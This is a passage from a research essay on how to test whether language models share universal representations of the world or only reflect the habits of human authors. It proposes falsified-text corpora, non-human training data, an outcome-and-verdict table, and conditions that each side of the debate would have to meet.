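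Replacing names is also a weak way to falsify text for this purpose. If every name changes consistently, the relations between the names stay the same, and similarity scores compare relations. The altered text is false only if something outside it, such as a photograph of Paris, fixes what the names refer to. A better corpus would change the relations between the names.

For example, a test could train three models on data about the same artificial island: one on accurate descriptions, one on descriptions by the same simulated authors that consistently put a third of the towns in the wrong places, and one only on instrument readings along random routes. If the world explains why text and instrument models agree, the accurate-text model should match the instrument model on all the towns, and the false-text model should match it only on the towns that its text puts in the right places. If the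 authors' habits explain the similarity, the two text models should resemble each other and neither should resemble the instrument model. The false descriptions can't just swap east and west throughout, because that leaves every distance unchanged and a Procrustes rotation can include a reflection.

### Data with the statistics of text but no author

Human text has statistical properties, such as a few very common words and many rare ones, that may have little to do with its subject. To separate the effects of these properties from the effects of the subject, researchers need data that has the same properties but that nobody wrote.

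*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) generated such data from grids of 12 by 12 cells. Each cell has one of ten states, and at every step a small network with random weights updates it from its neighbours. Each block of four cells is one token, so there are 10,000 possible tokens, and some are more common than others, much as some words are. Every sequence follows its own random rule, which the model has to work out from the sequence.

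Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million of these tokens before training them on ordinary text. This first stage lowered the models' perplexity on text (a measure of how uncertain their predictions are) by up to 6 per cent, and they reached a given perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. It helped even more than a first stage with 1.6 billion tokens of natural language. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers. The token embeddings were discarded between the two stages, so the models couldn't simply have reused their tokens as words.

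Models can therefore learn something useful for text from data that no one wrote. They seem to learn a mechanism, such as how to find a rule in a sequence, since the cellular automaton grids contain nothing about dogs or months. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), which also uses data from simple algorithms, likewise suggests that such data may teach mechanisms that apply to any kind of data.

Neither result shows that the models represent text the same way as models trained on text alone. Lee and colleagues report that attention behaves differently in models that went through the first stage, even though the later text was the same. A direct test would compare the geometry of English concepts in models with and without the first stage. If the geometry matched while attention differed, the text would have determined the models' representations but not the mechanism that produces them.

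### Outcomes and verdicts

No published experiment seems to combine all these parts. The table shows how the main outcomes would bear on the dispute, assuming calibrated scores, equal performance and enough pairs. "Falls to the floor" means the score is no higher than for untrained models or models of unrelated worlds.

| Outcome for a particular structure | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Similarity falls to the floor when the models share no documents | Supports the same-documents claim |
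| Similarity survives different documents and languages, but text models don't match models of photographs or instrument data about the same things | Supports the same-authors claim |
| Text models match models of photographs that people chose, but not models of similar scenes recorded without human selection | Supports the human-filter claim |
| Similarity survives every change of data but falls to the floor when the learner changes | The learner is responsible, which counts against both text alone and the universal-structure claim |
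| Different learners form different structures from the same text | Refutes the claim that text alone is sufficient, but not the sceptic's claim about evidence |
| Similarity survives every change of data and learner, and text models match instrument models only where the text is accurate | Supports the universal-structure claim |
| Untrained models or models of unrelated worlds are just as similar | Supports neither side |

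These conclusions apply to one structure at a time. Models might share a map of cities because the cities have real locations, but share a way of sorting jokes into kinds because people sort them that way. Averaging over many concepts would hide this difference.

### What each side has to show

To establish that a structure is universal, researchers would need to meet all of these conditions:

1. They name the structure and say how they will measure it before they look at the models.
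2. It appears in learners that differ in architecture, objective and optimiser.
3. It appears in models trained on human text and in models trained on data about the same things from a non-human source.
4. Its scores are above those for shuffled pairs, untrained models and models of unrelated worlds.
5. Interventions show that the models use it.

The last condition matters because a model can contain a structure without using it in the expected way. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, which suggests that it could find the month six months after August by moving halfway round. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that the model instead uses the same mechanism, including the same neurons, that it uses to add ordinary numbers in base 10. The model may still use the circle for other purposes.

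A visible shape can also suggest more than a model represents. The days of the week form a ring too, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports evidence that the regions between the seven days don't correspond to meaningful states, such as a time between Monday and Tuesday. Two models with this ring may therefore share only the seven points, without a continuous representation of the week.

Park's experiment gives another reason to intervene, because the model could answer questions using a shared map and still store new information elsewhere. After training on all seven tasks, the model had a clear internal map of the world. Park then trained it further on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. When these questions were about angles, the model could use the new cities in other tasks as well, but when they were about distances, it could use them only for distances.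 When the further training combined distances with another task, the errors in the new cities' decoded positions were often nearly ten times as large as when it combined two other tasks.

Sceptics would have to meet equally demanding conditions:

1. They name the human contribution and the structure it should produce before they look at the models.
2. Changing that contribution while the world stays the same changes the structure as predicted.
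3. Models trained on data about the same things, but without that contribution, learn their data equally well and don't develop the structure.
4. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a similarity of any importance. A difference from the floor that isn't statistically significant could just mean that there were too few pairs.
5. To show that text alone is responsible, they find the same structure in very different learners trained on the same text.

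These conditions apply only to sceptics who claim that human text is the cause, not to those who say that universal structure remains unproven.

### Cost, contamination and test inputs

With eight combinations, 16 pairs in each and no model used twice, the design needs 256 models. Training that many small models is feasible. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) trained 2,000 models on one GPU, in a project that used about 150,000 core-hours. Training 256 models with hundreds of billions of parameters would be extremely expensive. A negative result from small models alone would be limited evidence, because Huh and colleagues expect models to converge as they become more capable, and they could reply that the small models weren't capable enough yet. Researchers would need to test several sizes to see whether the remainder grows.

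Human text can also influence data that supposedly contains none. If a language model writes the descriptions of an artificial world, they reflect what it learned from human text. TinyStories, which Li and colleagues used, has this problem for a test of human authorship because OpenAI's models wrote it. Generating the descriptions with a fixed set of rules is safer, although people still write the rules. The tokeniser also needs to be chosen carefully, because Fu and colleagues found that how a tokeniser divides numbers can determine which structure a model develops.

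The hardest problem may be finding inputs that both models can take, since a language model can't process a grid of cells and a DNA model can't process a caption. Researchers usually pair different descriptions of one thing, such as a photograph and its caption, but then a person has decided what the caption mentions. In an artificial world, a program could produce a name, a picture and an instrument reading for every object without a person making choices about each one.

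Where no such pairs exist, researchers could train a small adapter that converts one kind of input into vectors the other model accepts. But the adapter itself might create the similarity they are trying to measure. They would have to test it on new objects, train an equally powerful adapter for an untrained model as a control, and count only the similarity beyond what the control produces.

### What would count against the human filter

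Some versions of the human-filter claim cover every possible dataset. Stakenborg argues that broader data would not solve the problem, because even a collection of every dataset is "everything-as-measured-by-us". For example, people choose the resolution of satellite images, and medical scans reflect the categories of human medicine.

Sceptics can make the claim testable by naming the filter they think is responsible and the data that lacks it. If the filter is the choice of scene, the data could be pictures from cameras that shoot at random times and places. If it is the range of light that people can see, the data could be infrared or radar images of the same places. In each case, the claim predicts that agreement with language models will fall when the filter is absent, and it would lose support if agreement stayed the same.

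Stakenborg also argues that physical theories at different scales often don't join smoothly, so a model trained on data from all scales might develop a patchwork of representations instead of a single one. This argument doesn't depend on who collected the data. Researchers could test the prediction by simulating a material and training some models on its atoms, some on its large-scale behaviour and some on both. A patchwork would count against a single universal representation, though every capable learner could still develop each part.

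A defender of the human-filter claim could still reply that people built the random cameras and wrote the simulation. But if the defender accepts no data as free of the filter, the claim is about the limits of human knowledge, and similarity between models is not evidence for or against it.
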